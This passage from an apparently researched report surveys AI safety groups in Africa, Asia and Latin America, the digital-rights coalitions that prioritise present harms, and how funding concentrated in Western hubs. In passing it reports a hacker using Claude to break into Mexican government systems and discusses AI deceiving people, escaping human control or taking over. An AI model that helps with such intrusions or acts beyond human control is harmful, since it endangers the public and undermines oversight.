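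By the time of the appeal, the chapter had raised just over €5,000 from volunteers and the wider PauseAI movement, and that money had paid for all its activities since it began. Momanyi lists community meetups, flyering and talks with policymakers and teachers. The chapter also planned university workshops, and it uses donations to lobby for regulation. Like a European PauseAI chapter, it addresses both the public and officials, but with far less money. Momanyi doesn't say how many people attended or how officials responded, so the chapter's reach is hard to judge.

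The appeal originally described the office as the first AI safety hub in Africa. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, an American training programme for safety researchers, asked whether the Equiano Institute was the first. Momanyi changed the claim to the first hub in Kenya. Even that is doubtful, because the ILINA research programme had been running in Nairobi since 2022. PauseAI Kenya is more plausibly the first Kenyan group to campaign publicly on catastrophic risk.

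PauseAI Nigeria is newer, and PauseAI lists Khadija Sabiu as its leader. In February 2026 the chapter joined an international campaign before the AI summit in New Delhi, in which citizens signed a petition and emailed their own country's policymakers. PauseAI's campaign page offered a tool for emailing policymakers in 14 countries, 11 of them in Europe. Nigeria was the only one in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

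PauseAI accepted the Nigerian chapter's policy lead, Habeeb Abdul, for its training conference for organisers in London in September 2026. It offered free entry and three nights' accommodation but couldn't pay for the journey. Abdul writes in *Attending PauseCon London 2026* that the flight from Abuja and local transport would cost $1,300 to $1,800. Abdul had raised nothing in the previous year, and the appeal had attracted no offers. PauseAI gives small grants to national groups but encourages them to raise their own money.

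AI safety activity in Central Africa has been sporadic. PauseAI's plans for February 2025 included protests in Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména, the capital of Chad. Mianguila, who organised the Brazzaville event, demanded in *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville* an immediate suspension of AI development until its safety was established, along with strict rules in the Republic of Congo and abroad. PauseAI's later history of the protests mentions only Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as newcomers, so the events in Brazzaville and N'Djaména may have been tiny or may not have happened.

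Africa's training and research programmes are better established. ILINA is the oldest with a known starting date. By spring 2024, it had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years and was recruiting for a third (ILINA, 2024). The seminar lasts 12 weeks and introduces undergraduates to large, neglected problems. Students in Nairobi attend in person and others across Africa join online. Some alumni have since held research fellowships abroad, including the one at ITAM that later closed.

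ILINA also runs a junior research fellowship to bring Africans into work on existential risk from AI. On Manifund, it asked for money to raise the stipends to $12,000 each, in line with similar programmes. Governance fellows can choose to write for officials. One topic suggested in ILINA's plans for its fifth year is how African governments could use test results, and data on AI's effects in their own countries, to make policy. This could give local research to officials in Kenya, the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The programme has no public campaign, so any influence on policy would have to come through its research.

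AI Safety South Africa is based in Cape Town. Its biggest recent project, which ended in April 2026, was a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The programme is expensive for the region. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for stipends. One reason to hold it in Cape Town is that strict visa rules keep some African researchers out of programmes elsewhere.

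South Africa may also get something close to an anchor institution. The Global Center on AI Governance has a multi-year grant, supported by the British and Canadian governments, to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. A university hub with several years of funding could outlast any one organiser. But the centre studies what "safety" means in African settings, so catastrophic risk may be only part of the hub's agenda.

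Several volunteer groups started elsewhere in Africa in 2025. AI Safety East Africa received more than 150 applications for its courses and accepted 40 learners, as many as its volunteers could teach. The learners came from Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Sudan, and 22 of them graduated. In *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, Kyalo asked for as little as $500 to keep the group going and warned that it might otherwise become inactive. The founders had paid for everything themselves, and the appeal had raised nothing with 29 days left.

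Nigeria has two groups with similar names. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which Abdul co-founded, offers students a free four-week online course and initially planned groups at four to six universities. It also wants African delegates to have a meaningful role at the 2027 summit in Geneva. Its website focuses mostly on harms Nigerians may already have met, such as loan decisions by software trained on foreign data, but also covers safety research and biosecurity. AI Safety Nigeria, which Ayuba Tuodolo founded, has reading groups at two universities. Its *Learn & Launch* mentions a national AI safety summit with the head of NITDA, the government's information technology agency, as the main speaker. The group has almost no funding, so this suggests that small groups can get access to officials in Abuja fairly easily.

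### Asia

The Sri Lankan group counted fewer AI safety groups in Asia and the Pacific combined than in Africa, although Asia has more than half of the world's people. PauseAI has no organised chapter in Asia.

India has the most people taking part. In Apart Research's hackathon, teams in New Delhi submitted 21 projects and teams in Bengaluru submitted 14, more in total than the hub cities of any other country. Only four of those 35 projects ranked in the top fifth of all entries, and none won a prize. Sri Lanka AI SGE describes AI Safety India as a fast-growing research group. Neither the hackathon nor the group's research is a public campaign.

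Singapore has the most developed programme for researchers. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) planned its first residential fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* asks for people with a record of strong technical work who will move to Singapore for three months. Fellows work on subjects such as loss of control and the governance of AI agents, and produce papers, policy briefs or blog posts. Singapore can bring researchers in, unlike Buenos Aires, which mostly sends them elsewhere. This is partly because Singapore is rich and easy to reach, which few cities in the region are.

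The Philippines has a community group, AI Safety Philippines. In Vietnam, antoan.ai publishes AI safety material in Vietnamese and English. This may be the most promising model for reaching ordinary readers, and the Sri Lankan group is considering doing the same in Sinhala and Tamil. Vietnam also had three hackathon sites, in Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi and Da Nang, with 17 projects between them. In the United Arab Emirates, AI Safety UAE publishes selected material online but has no courses running.

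AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works across the region, concentrates on officials. It trains civil servants and brings policymakers and researchers together.

Japan and South Korea have little AI safety advocacy, although they have money, universities and technology companies. Both governments have set up AI safety institutes, and Japan has had a small study group, AI Safety Tokyo. But Western campaigners haven't organised in either country, and programmes for poorer countries don't cover them. Apart Research, for example, aimed its hackathon at the Global South, so Japanese and Korean students had no local site. In China, the state limits what AI safety groups can do in public.

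### Volunteers, audiences and closures

The table gives the groups and programmes whose starting date is known.

| Group or programme | Began | Scale | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Kenya | 2022 | Yearly seminar and fellowship | Undergraduates, researchers |
| BAISH, Argentina | 2024 | 250+ in chat group, 16 volunteers | Students |
| AISAR, Argentina | 2025 | 6 scholars, then 15 | Advanced students |
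| PauseAI Kenya | 2025 | Office with room for 10 volunteers | Public, officials |
| PauseAI Nigeria | Late 2025 | Volunteer chapter | Public, officials |
| AI Safety East Africa | 2025 | 40 learners, 22 graduates | Students, young professionals |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | 2025 | 250+ members, team of six | Students |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, South Africa | 2026 | 10 fellows | Researchers |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | 2026 | Three months, full-time | Experienced researchers |

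Only the two PauseAI chapters have the public as a main audience. A few other groups publish for general readers, such as antoan.ai in Vietnam and AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which posts free articles every week. Their work could develop into public campaigns, but for now it is closer to teaching.

Some people also help run more than one of these groups. Abdul, for example, is policy lead of PauseAI Nigeria, co-founded AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded a student group, and works as an intern for a British company. Three Nigerian organisations would lose a leader if Abdul took a job in London.

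Most of these groups have nobody paid to do the work. The organiser in Bogotá argues that the group was held back by the organiser's time rather than by talent or money, since a weekend cost so little. But the same person asks for funding to do the job full-time, so the group was limited by the lack of money for a salary. BAISH's grants also cover events but not staff. A donor who pays for a hackathon sees a result within days, but a local organiser's salary may take years to produce a visible one.

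At least two programmes have closed, Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship, which were the two best known in Latin America. Others may have closed too, because volunteer groups that run out of energy rarely announce that they have stopped. Western groups also close, including three on McAleese's list, but a closure matters less in a country with dozens of organisations than in Brazil or Mexico, which each had only a handful.

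## Why do most civil-society groups in the Global South work on other AI harms?

Many people in Brazil, Kenya and India campaign on AI, but few focus on catastrophic risk. They work for digital-rights organisations, research institutes, workers' associations and residents' groups. Most are concerned with surveillance, discrimination, working conditions, personal data and dependence on foreign companies.

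### An established field with its own agenda

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) is a network of 25 organisations that lobbies international bodies. It includes European and American groups; Derechos Digitales, which works across Latin America; Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town; and others from Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia. When they began working on AI, many of these groups already had contacts in government and were used to approaching issues through human rights.

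Southern institutions also do large-scale research on these harms. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa works with partners in Kenya, Egypt, Sri Lanka, Uruguay and Jamaica to publish the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 countries. A researcher in each country gathered evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The researchers identified 615 projects led by civil-society groups, but that total includes both rich and poor countries, so it doesn't show how many of the projects are Southern.

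The Global South Alliance, a coalition of Southern civil-society groups, wrote *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for the first session of that UN forum. The alliance argues that poorer countries supply data, raw materials, energy, water, land and insecure labour, while a few companies and governments elsewhere design the systems and write the standards. It warns of "ethics dumping", in which developers test experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. It also fears that governments will become too dependent on one foreign supplier to switch.

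Other groups want the remedy to reflect that imbalance. In its submission to the United Nations, the Global Digital Justice Forum borrows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations, under which every country must act but those that did most to cause a problem must do most about it. The Tech Global Institute, a policy group, wants AI systems to be audited by regional units and tested in more languages. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the institute also objects when people treat Asian, African or Latin American policies as local copies of European or American ones.

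In 2026 these coalitions campaigned to shape the UN Dialogue. The Global Digital Rights Coalition asked for a permanent agenda item on human rights and gender equality. Both it and the Global South Alliance wanted governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that threaten human rights too severely to be allowed. They also wanted standards to implement the moratoria on high-risk systems that the UN's human rights office had called for in 2021.

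They got part of what they wanted from the Dialogue. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's office for digital technology, the co-chairs list four areas in which they saw views converging. These include respect for human rights, with particular attention to children, but no ban on any use of AI. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, credit the Dialogue with bringing long-standing civil-society concerns into a meeting of governments. But the Dialogue has no power to enforce anything, and they noticed that it included little discussion of AI in warfare or domestic surveillance.

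### Why nearby harms come first

One reason is that these harms often affect the groups' own countries. In June 2024 a largely young crowd of Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised taxes on everyday necessities. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe how networks of newly created accounts promoted pro-government hashtags, posting identical text and AI-generated pictures within minutes of one another. Some of the pictures showed protesters with Russian flags, to suggest foreign meddling. The government ordered an internet shutdown, and Kenya's human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since the protests began. The protesters also used AI, including a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. A Kenyan rights group that had watched this would have good reason to make the state's use of AI its top priority.

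Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments in their index had used AI in ways that pose serious risks to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use. In poorer countries, 78% of the AI policy measures in the index are non-binding, compared with 42% in richer ones. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes the weaker rules to a lack of bargaining power rather than a lack of legal skill, because governments struggle to regulate technology that they depend on and can't replace.

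Other groups form around a workplace or a neighbourhood. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association seeks better conditions for the people who annotate the images and text that AI systems learn from. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) also describes protests in India against very large data centres proposed by Amazon in Mumbai and by Google and the Adani group in Visakhapatnam. The protesters fear shortages of water and electricity, a concern that applies whether or not the centres run dangerous AI models.

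In Latin America, the Global South Alliance suggests using the Escazú Agreement, a regional environmental treaty, against harmful data-centre projects. Under the treaty, people have rights to information about environmental decisions, a part in making them and access to justice. Residents' groups can therefore make specific demands of officials, whereas no comparable treaty covers loss of control over AI.

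Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that policymakers in Asia are struggling just to keep up with AI from abroad, and that discussion of catastrophic risk has barely advanced there. They want training for regulators, judges and auditors before anything more ambitious.

### What African governments emphasise

Governments in Africa mostly treat AI as a way to grow their economies. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They graded each document by hand on criteria such as how strongly it presented AI as a driver of development and how much attention it gave to risk.

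All 14 strategies received the top grade for emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low, and the rest fell in between. In their speeches, the governments of Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda presented AI mainly as a source of growth, while Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union talked more about rules.

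Iluobe and Selvan define safety broadly, so even a high grade doesn't mean that a government worries about catastrophe. Almost all the risks they found were what they call "proximate" ones, such as disinformation, biased software, privacy breaches, cybercrime and lost jobs. They found very little on "structural" risks, which include advanced AI with harmful goals and the concentration of power in a few companies or states.

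The study is small, and the grades are two people's judgements. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety while its speeches scored low, so a government's score can depend on which documents are graded. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language problems and chose statements in which AI was the main subject. The countries in the sample are also among the most active on AI in Africa. The African Union's submission to the UN raised loss of control, so the study's conclusion that existing frameworks seem to ignore structural risks altogether is too strong when applied to African institutions.

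Iluobe and Selvan think it is only partly right to call AI safety a luxury that governments turn to after they have dealt with hospitals and electricity, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa. Another of their explanations also fits civil society. Near-term harms have identifiable victims, create political pressure at home and fall within the duties of existing regulators. Loss of control has no obvious regulator and no victims yet, so organisations that usually represent wronged people have nobody to represent.

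### Model risk and deployment risk

Liz Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, thinks the international safety agenda is too narrow. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. Model risk comes from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving people, helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control. Deployment risk arises when an institution uses a system in a particular society. Orembo accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns, but argues that AI safety institutes concentrate on them and so miss most of the harm that Africans experience.

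These harms come from everyday uses of AI. A credit-scoring program shuts out informal workers because they have no formal records. An automated welfare system cuts off a payment with no way to appeal. A medical translation tool fails in a language that nobody tested. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Each of these systems could have passed every pre-release test for dangerous capabilities.

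Orembo also argues that safety measures such as transparency reports work where a journalist can read the report, a regulator can demand changes and a court can award damages. Where those institutions are weak, the same report may change nothing. Orembo therefore wants more than African seats at existing meetings. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because 54 national ones would be unrealistic, and wants it to test imported systems in African languages and conditions.

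The argument is convincing about testing. A safety certificate issued in London doesn't show whether a chatbot translates drug names correctly into Luo for a clinic in Kisumu, and somebody could find out fairly cheaply. The argument is weaker as a way to divide up the world's AI risks, because a model's capabilities can harm people in countries where nobody has deployed it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* mentions a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that an unidentified hacker had used Anthropic's model Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Mexico was exposed because the model could help with hacking, regardless of any safeguards Mexican agencies had placed on their own use of AI.

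### Could present harms lead to loss of control?

Some campaigners reply that model risk and deployment risk are part of the same process. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra that gradual disempowerment worries her more than a sudden malfunction in, for example, military systems. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI, and governments find it easier to ignore people who no longer contribute much to the economy. Even if the state pays everyone a basic income, citizens may lose the influence they had when their work was needed.

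The Kenyan and welfare examples fit this account quite well. A person who can't challenge an automated decision has lost a little influence over their own life, and a government that can flood a protest with synthetic posts has less need to listen to the protesters. Iluobe and Selvan draw a similar link between their own two categories, arguing that widespread disinformation weakens democratic accountability, which makes a country less able to stop a company or ruler from using AI to take power.

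The connection also works as a campaign message. One reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objected to safety advocates who dismiss complaints about racist AI. The reader would instead tell people that developers can't reliably remove the racism even if they want to, which is a small, visible example of their inability to control the system.

But a shared cause doesn't lead to the same demands. An international treaty to pause frontier models wouldn't stop Kenya's credit-scoring software, and a right to appeal credit scores in Nairobi would do little to keep a company in San Francisco from losing control of its most advanced model. The demands probably overlap most where campaigners want to make powerful institutions answerable, for example through disclosure rules, independent testing and liability for developers.

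The remaining disagreement is about probability and time. The head of CeSIA, the French think tank, quotes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now. Anyone who believes a number near that will see loss of control as the most urgent problem for Kenyans as well as Californians, particularly since it may be irreversible. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see little reason to take a lawyer off a surveillance case. Most digital-rights groups start from harms they can document and don't argue about the probability of a takeover.

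### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

The Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Rights Coalition both told the UN to move beyond what they called the narrow focus on "AI safety" at earlier AI summits. They want policy to be based on people's experience instead of hypothetical future risks. Their statements share much of the same wording, so they are better read as one position with many supporters than as two independent judgements. The groups fear that if ministers focus a summit on rogue AI, they won't address the pay of people who label data.

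Adams and colleagues offer some support for this charge. They found that safety and security is among the fastest-growing areas of AI governance and that much of the new policy concerns technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries, or 36%, have policies on AI-enabled misinformation and violence. But "safety and security" in their index includes much that is unrelated to human extinction. The figures also don't show that governments neglected misinformation because they were busy with technical safeguards.

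Catastrophic risk has not taken over the diplomatic agenda since the summit at Bletchley Park, which it may have dominated. According to the head of CeSIA, the most recent G7 meeting prioritized child safety among AI risks, and its ministers left loss of control out of their declaration, although they included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

The head of CeSIA makes the reverse complaint, that most decision-makers are busy with bias and deepfakes while companies race to build superintelligence. Each camp thinks the other has officials' attention. Both could be partly right, because officials in different meetings hear different things. Officials may also pay little attention to either camp compared with investment and growth.

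Distrust of American advocates makes the dispute harder to settle. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, said after the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that people in global policy circles considered it slightly impolite to talk about very powerful AI, and that they saw artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an American imperialist idea. This is one American's impression, reported secondhand in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, so it is weak evidence of what Indian officials or campaigners thought. According to the same account, Ball changed some minds in Delhi by bringing a report. The head of CeSIA sees the episode as a reason to have advocates who are independent of American companies.

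Similar suspicion came up at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A country can be worried about frontier AI and still suspect that the leading countries will use safety as an excuse to stay ahead.

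### Is this a Southern pattern?

The 1,534 written submissions to the UN Dialogue provide a rough test of whether neglect of catastrophic risk is limited to the Global South. CeSIA's staff found few mentions of superintelligence and takeover in them. They also searched for other subjects, which allows a comparison.

| Subject | Submissions | Share of 1,534 |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| "Red lines" | More than 200 | At least 13% |
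| Loss of control or similar, in any wording | 108 | 7% |
| Risks from biology, such as engineered disease | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The head of CeSIA examined the submissions that seemed to discuss AI pursuing its own goals and found that only about nine, or 0.6% of the total, described the danger as extinction, permanent human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

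Word counts can mislead because groups use the same terms for different concerns. Many submissions call for red lines, but the Global South Alliance uses the phrase for systems that violate human rights, while CeSIA wants red lines against catastrophic risks as well. The word "existential" also varies in meaning. Orembo applies it to the slow harm of being denied credit or welfare, and African participants at an ITU meeting in 2025 called inclusion existential because they feared that AI's development would leave the continent behind.

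Groups that prioritize "safety" also don't necessarily support the AI safety movement, because they may mean something different by the word. The UN announced that governments were the only group to put help with skills and technology first, and that most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. The Global South Alliance also chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as a priority, but explained that for the South this must include democratic oversight and public accountability.

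Some organisations also keep their concerns to themselves. About ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed an earlier call for AI red lines, sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks, because they worried that officials who disagreed would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and wrote its own submission. The low counts therefore understate how many groups privately worry about catastrophe, though probably not by enough to change the overall pattern.

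The term counts aren't divided by region, but they put a rough limit on how many submissions from outside Asia and Africa raised loss of control. Aneja and Gupta say that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. If the share was 55%, about 690 came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania. Even if all 108 submissions that raised loss of control were among those 690, about 84% of the 690 would have left it out. The real figure must be higher, because the 108 included submissions from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute.

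Many Northern groups and scholars share the priorities of the Southern coalitions. European and American members of the Global Digital Rights Coalition signed its criticism of "AI safety". Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher in Berlin, went further in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026). She asked the UN for "no nonsense" about AI being an existential threat and wanted it to treat AI as a product whose makers are legally liable. By contrast, the human rights group IHRB lists loss of control alongside accidents and malicious use in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and asks for independent checks and compulsory incident reporting.

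The regions do seem to differ in the number of specialist organisations. The reader of the CeSIA essay who found the 108 submissions quoted eight of them as examples, and only the African Union's came clearly from the Global South. Most of the others came from bodies in North America and Europe, several of which exist to work on severe AI risks, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The eight were hand-picked, not randomly sampled, but they fit the other evidence better than the idea that Northern civil society as a whole is preoccupied with catastrophe. A rights group in Berlin may have much the same priorities as one in Bogotá, but it is more likely to have an AI safety organisation nearby.

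## How did funding and recruitment concentrate the field?

AI safety began in small groups in California and England, and most of its money and jobs have stayed close to them. Donors gave to people they knew, the funded groups attracted staff, and the staff attracted more donors.

### Origins in the Bay Area, Oxford and London

Two overlapping communities started the field. The rationalists formed around LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. His institute in the San Francisco Bay Area (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was concerned about superhuman AI by the early 2000s. Effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, took shape in Oxford around 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded an institute there in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival.

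The AI companies came partly out of the same circles. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first big investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and started the company in London in 2010. OpenAI followed in San Francisco in 2015. Two years later Open Philanthropy, also in San Francisco, gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who grew rich from Skype, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic and became one of the largest donors to AI safety.

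Newcomers have also tended to be people already close to the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) is by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, the American training programme. Most entrants the contractor had seen were programmers and others from related jobs, people starting careers in AI, or rationalists. They already knew the field existed and had useful skills or contacts. A few groups now look for outsiders, such as lawyers and actuaries, but the contractor treats this as new.

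### How donors choose

Suppose a researcher in Berkeley wants to start an organisation. A foundation's staff have met the researcher, or know somebody who has, so they can check the plan with a few phone calls. Their grant pays for three employees, who move to Berkeley because the jobs are there. A few years later, one of the three starts another organisation and another advises a donor, and both vouch for people they have worked with. Even if no funder is biased against Nairobi, an organiser there with an equally good plan has to convince strangers, and checking a stranger takes about as long for a request of $20,000 as for one of $200,000.

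The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, chooses grants through a procedure that could easily concentrate the field. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site whose figures need some caution, the fund has given away $141 million since 2019. Its 2025 round came to $34.33 million, 86% of it for AI safety. Six to 12 recommenders state how much they value each possible grant, and an algorithm then divides the money, favouring projects with an enthusiastic champion. Recommenders probably champion a project more readily if they have met its founders.

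Some funders also help run the organisations they fund. The MATS contractor kept finding the same people in senior posts at several organisations, and learned that they were frequent funders who had become leaders or advisers of groups they supported. Bernholz and Blake, in *AI Civil Society Database*, describe a Stanford project that began with a similar suspicion, that a small, closely connected group was behind hundreds of new organisations for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI. They offer the data to other researchers but do not say whether the suspicion was right, so the evidence for overlap between funders and leaders is still mostly anecdotal.

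Personal ties can also cost a group money. One reader of PauseAI's June 2026 appeal for funds refused to give to it or to PauseAI US, a separate organisation, largely because the American group's director had attacked the reader and others on social media. Another reader read the same posts, liked many of them and considered donating. Arguments like this are normal in a small field where donors and campaigners meet at the same conferences, but donors are unlikely to discuss a group in Kampala.

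The newest donors work for AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that much of the staff's money could go to non-profits aligned with effective altruism. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion. AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has promised AI safety groups all the proceeds from shares in OpenAI, an earlier employer. Coxon had not yet chosen the recipients.

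These donors could pay for work anywhere, but most of them live around San Francisco, and their early political gifts stayed in the United States. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes a network that supports American candidates who favour AI safeguards. Six people had given to the network openly, including two Anthropic researchers and others linked to effective altruism or the Bay Area safety community. Money from AI companies is also awkward for public campaigners such as PauseAI US, which tells people that working for an AI company is wrong.

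### Why the hubs last

Sociologists have found that people usually join a movement because they know someone already in it. David Snow and two colleagues showed this for a range of movements in 1980. In 1986 Doug McAdam published a study of applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, so strength of conviction did little to distinguish those who went from those who withdrew. Ties to other participants and earlier experience of organising mattered more.

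McAdam's result concerns demanding commitments, and it may help explain why no chapters remained after protests in Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A protest takes only an afternoon, but people rarely spend years of evenings running a group unless their friends are doing it too.

PauseAI (2026), the June appeal, cites both studies as reasons to train organisers who then recruit people they know. This works well where somebody has already started organising. In Germany, local leaders emerge from the existing volunteers or from effective altruism and AI safety groups. About 80 people from 15 countries attended a PauseAI training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. However, recruiting through friends mostly reaches places where members have friends.

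Resource mobilisation theory, which the American sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald developed in the 1970s, provides another part of the explanation. They argued that grievances exist almost everywhere, so grievances alone can't explain why lasting movements appear in some places and not others. Money, staff, premises and contacts vary much more. On this view, worried publics in Nairobi and London could produce very different movements if London alone had people employed to organise them.

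Critics of the theory point out that poor people have won concessions through strikes and disruption with hardly any money. AI safety has a partial counterexample in CnAISDA, a Chinese network that represents the country's experts in international talks on frontier AI. It has no staff and almost no budget, which impressed the MATS contractor. But its members are established institutions that already pay their own researchers, whereas a volunteer group in Dar es Salaam has no such backing.

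### Following the money

No table of AI safety grants by country seems to exist. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an ongoing guide for people who seek or give grants, compares funders by money, number of grants and staff, but not by where recipients work. It also warns that some sums may appear twice because funders give through one another. Only individual grants therefore give a sense of scale.

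| Recipient | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Canada | C$300 million | Canadian and German governments, 2026 |
| Epoch AI, a research group | $22.7 million | Coefficient Giving, October 2026 |
| Public First, United States | $20 million | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Condor Camp and AISAR, Brazil and Argentina | $1.03 million | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, three grants |
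| PauseAI, all countries | Under $600,000 | All donors, 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI Kenya | Just over €5,000 | Volunteers and the PauseAI movement, since 2025 |

The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America believes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent roughly $800,000 on AI safety capacity in the region. That is probably too low, because its two grants for Condor Camp and one for AISAR add up to just over $1.03 million. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists one grant from Coefficient Giving that is about 22 times as large as those three combined. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't campaign, so the comparison shows how much the donor can spend on one organisation, not how much it spends on advocacy.

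Latin America has its own funding for AI, but not for AI safety. A regional development bank and Amazon's cloud business paid for LatamGPT, the region's language model, and national science councils fund AI research without setting any money aside for safety. Local institutions are also wary of programmes that depend on American effective altruists, because these could look like branches of someone else's project. This makes it harder for safety programmes to find a permanent host, and those without one have more trouble winning further grants.

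Groups in rich countries have more sources of funding. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will expand LawZero's research team, open an office in Berlin and pay for computing in Canada. European groups that work on other AI harms also have a fund nearby. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* announces grants averaging nearly €130,000 each.

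The collapse of FTX in November 2022 showed how much a thinly funded region depends on a single donor. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. According to the Brazilian researcher, its failure cancelled outreach across Latin America's effective altruism community, though there are no figures for how many events or jobs were lost. Groups in Berkeley and Oxford also lost grants, but they could turn to other donors who already knew them.

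The FTX crash doesn't explain every closure in the region. Condor Camp received its larger grant in 2024, well after the crash, and still closed. A foreign grant can pay for several summers of teaching without creating an institution that continues after the money is spent.

### PauseAI's finances

Public campaigning has been short of money even in the hubs. In December, Elmore appealed for donations in *AMA* (2024) after PauseAI US received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although it had won some smaller early grants. The Future of Life Institute has since become the movement's most visible backer, and in May its *PauseAI US* (2026) recorded a recommended grant of $200,000. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to the institute itself between 2017 and 2020, worth $626,000 in total.

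PauseAI, the international organisation, received money from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and announced four paid posts as a result: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters (PauseAI, 2025). The two chapter posts, in London and Paris, were the first that PauseAI paid people to fill. Those chapters were the obvious choice because they had volunteers, contacts in parliament and a record of protests, while the chapters that most needed a paid leader had weaker records.

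PauseAI's British chapter cost around £100,000 a year, and its director, Miller, wrote that the international organisation had covered the full cost. That must have been a large part of PauseAI's spending, since its total budget from 2023 to June 2026 was under $600,000 for more than 15 countries. Forethought, a research non-profit, sought more than six times that budget in a single fundraiser (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). PauseAI spreads its money more thinly among volunteers. In a winter appeal, it asked for €21,000 to give at least ten of them €175 a month throughout 2026.

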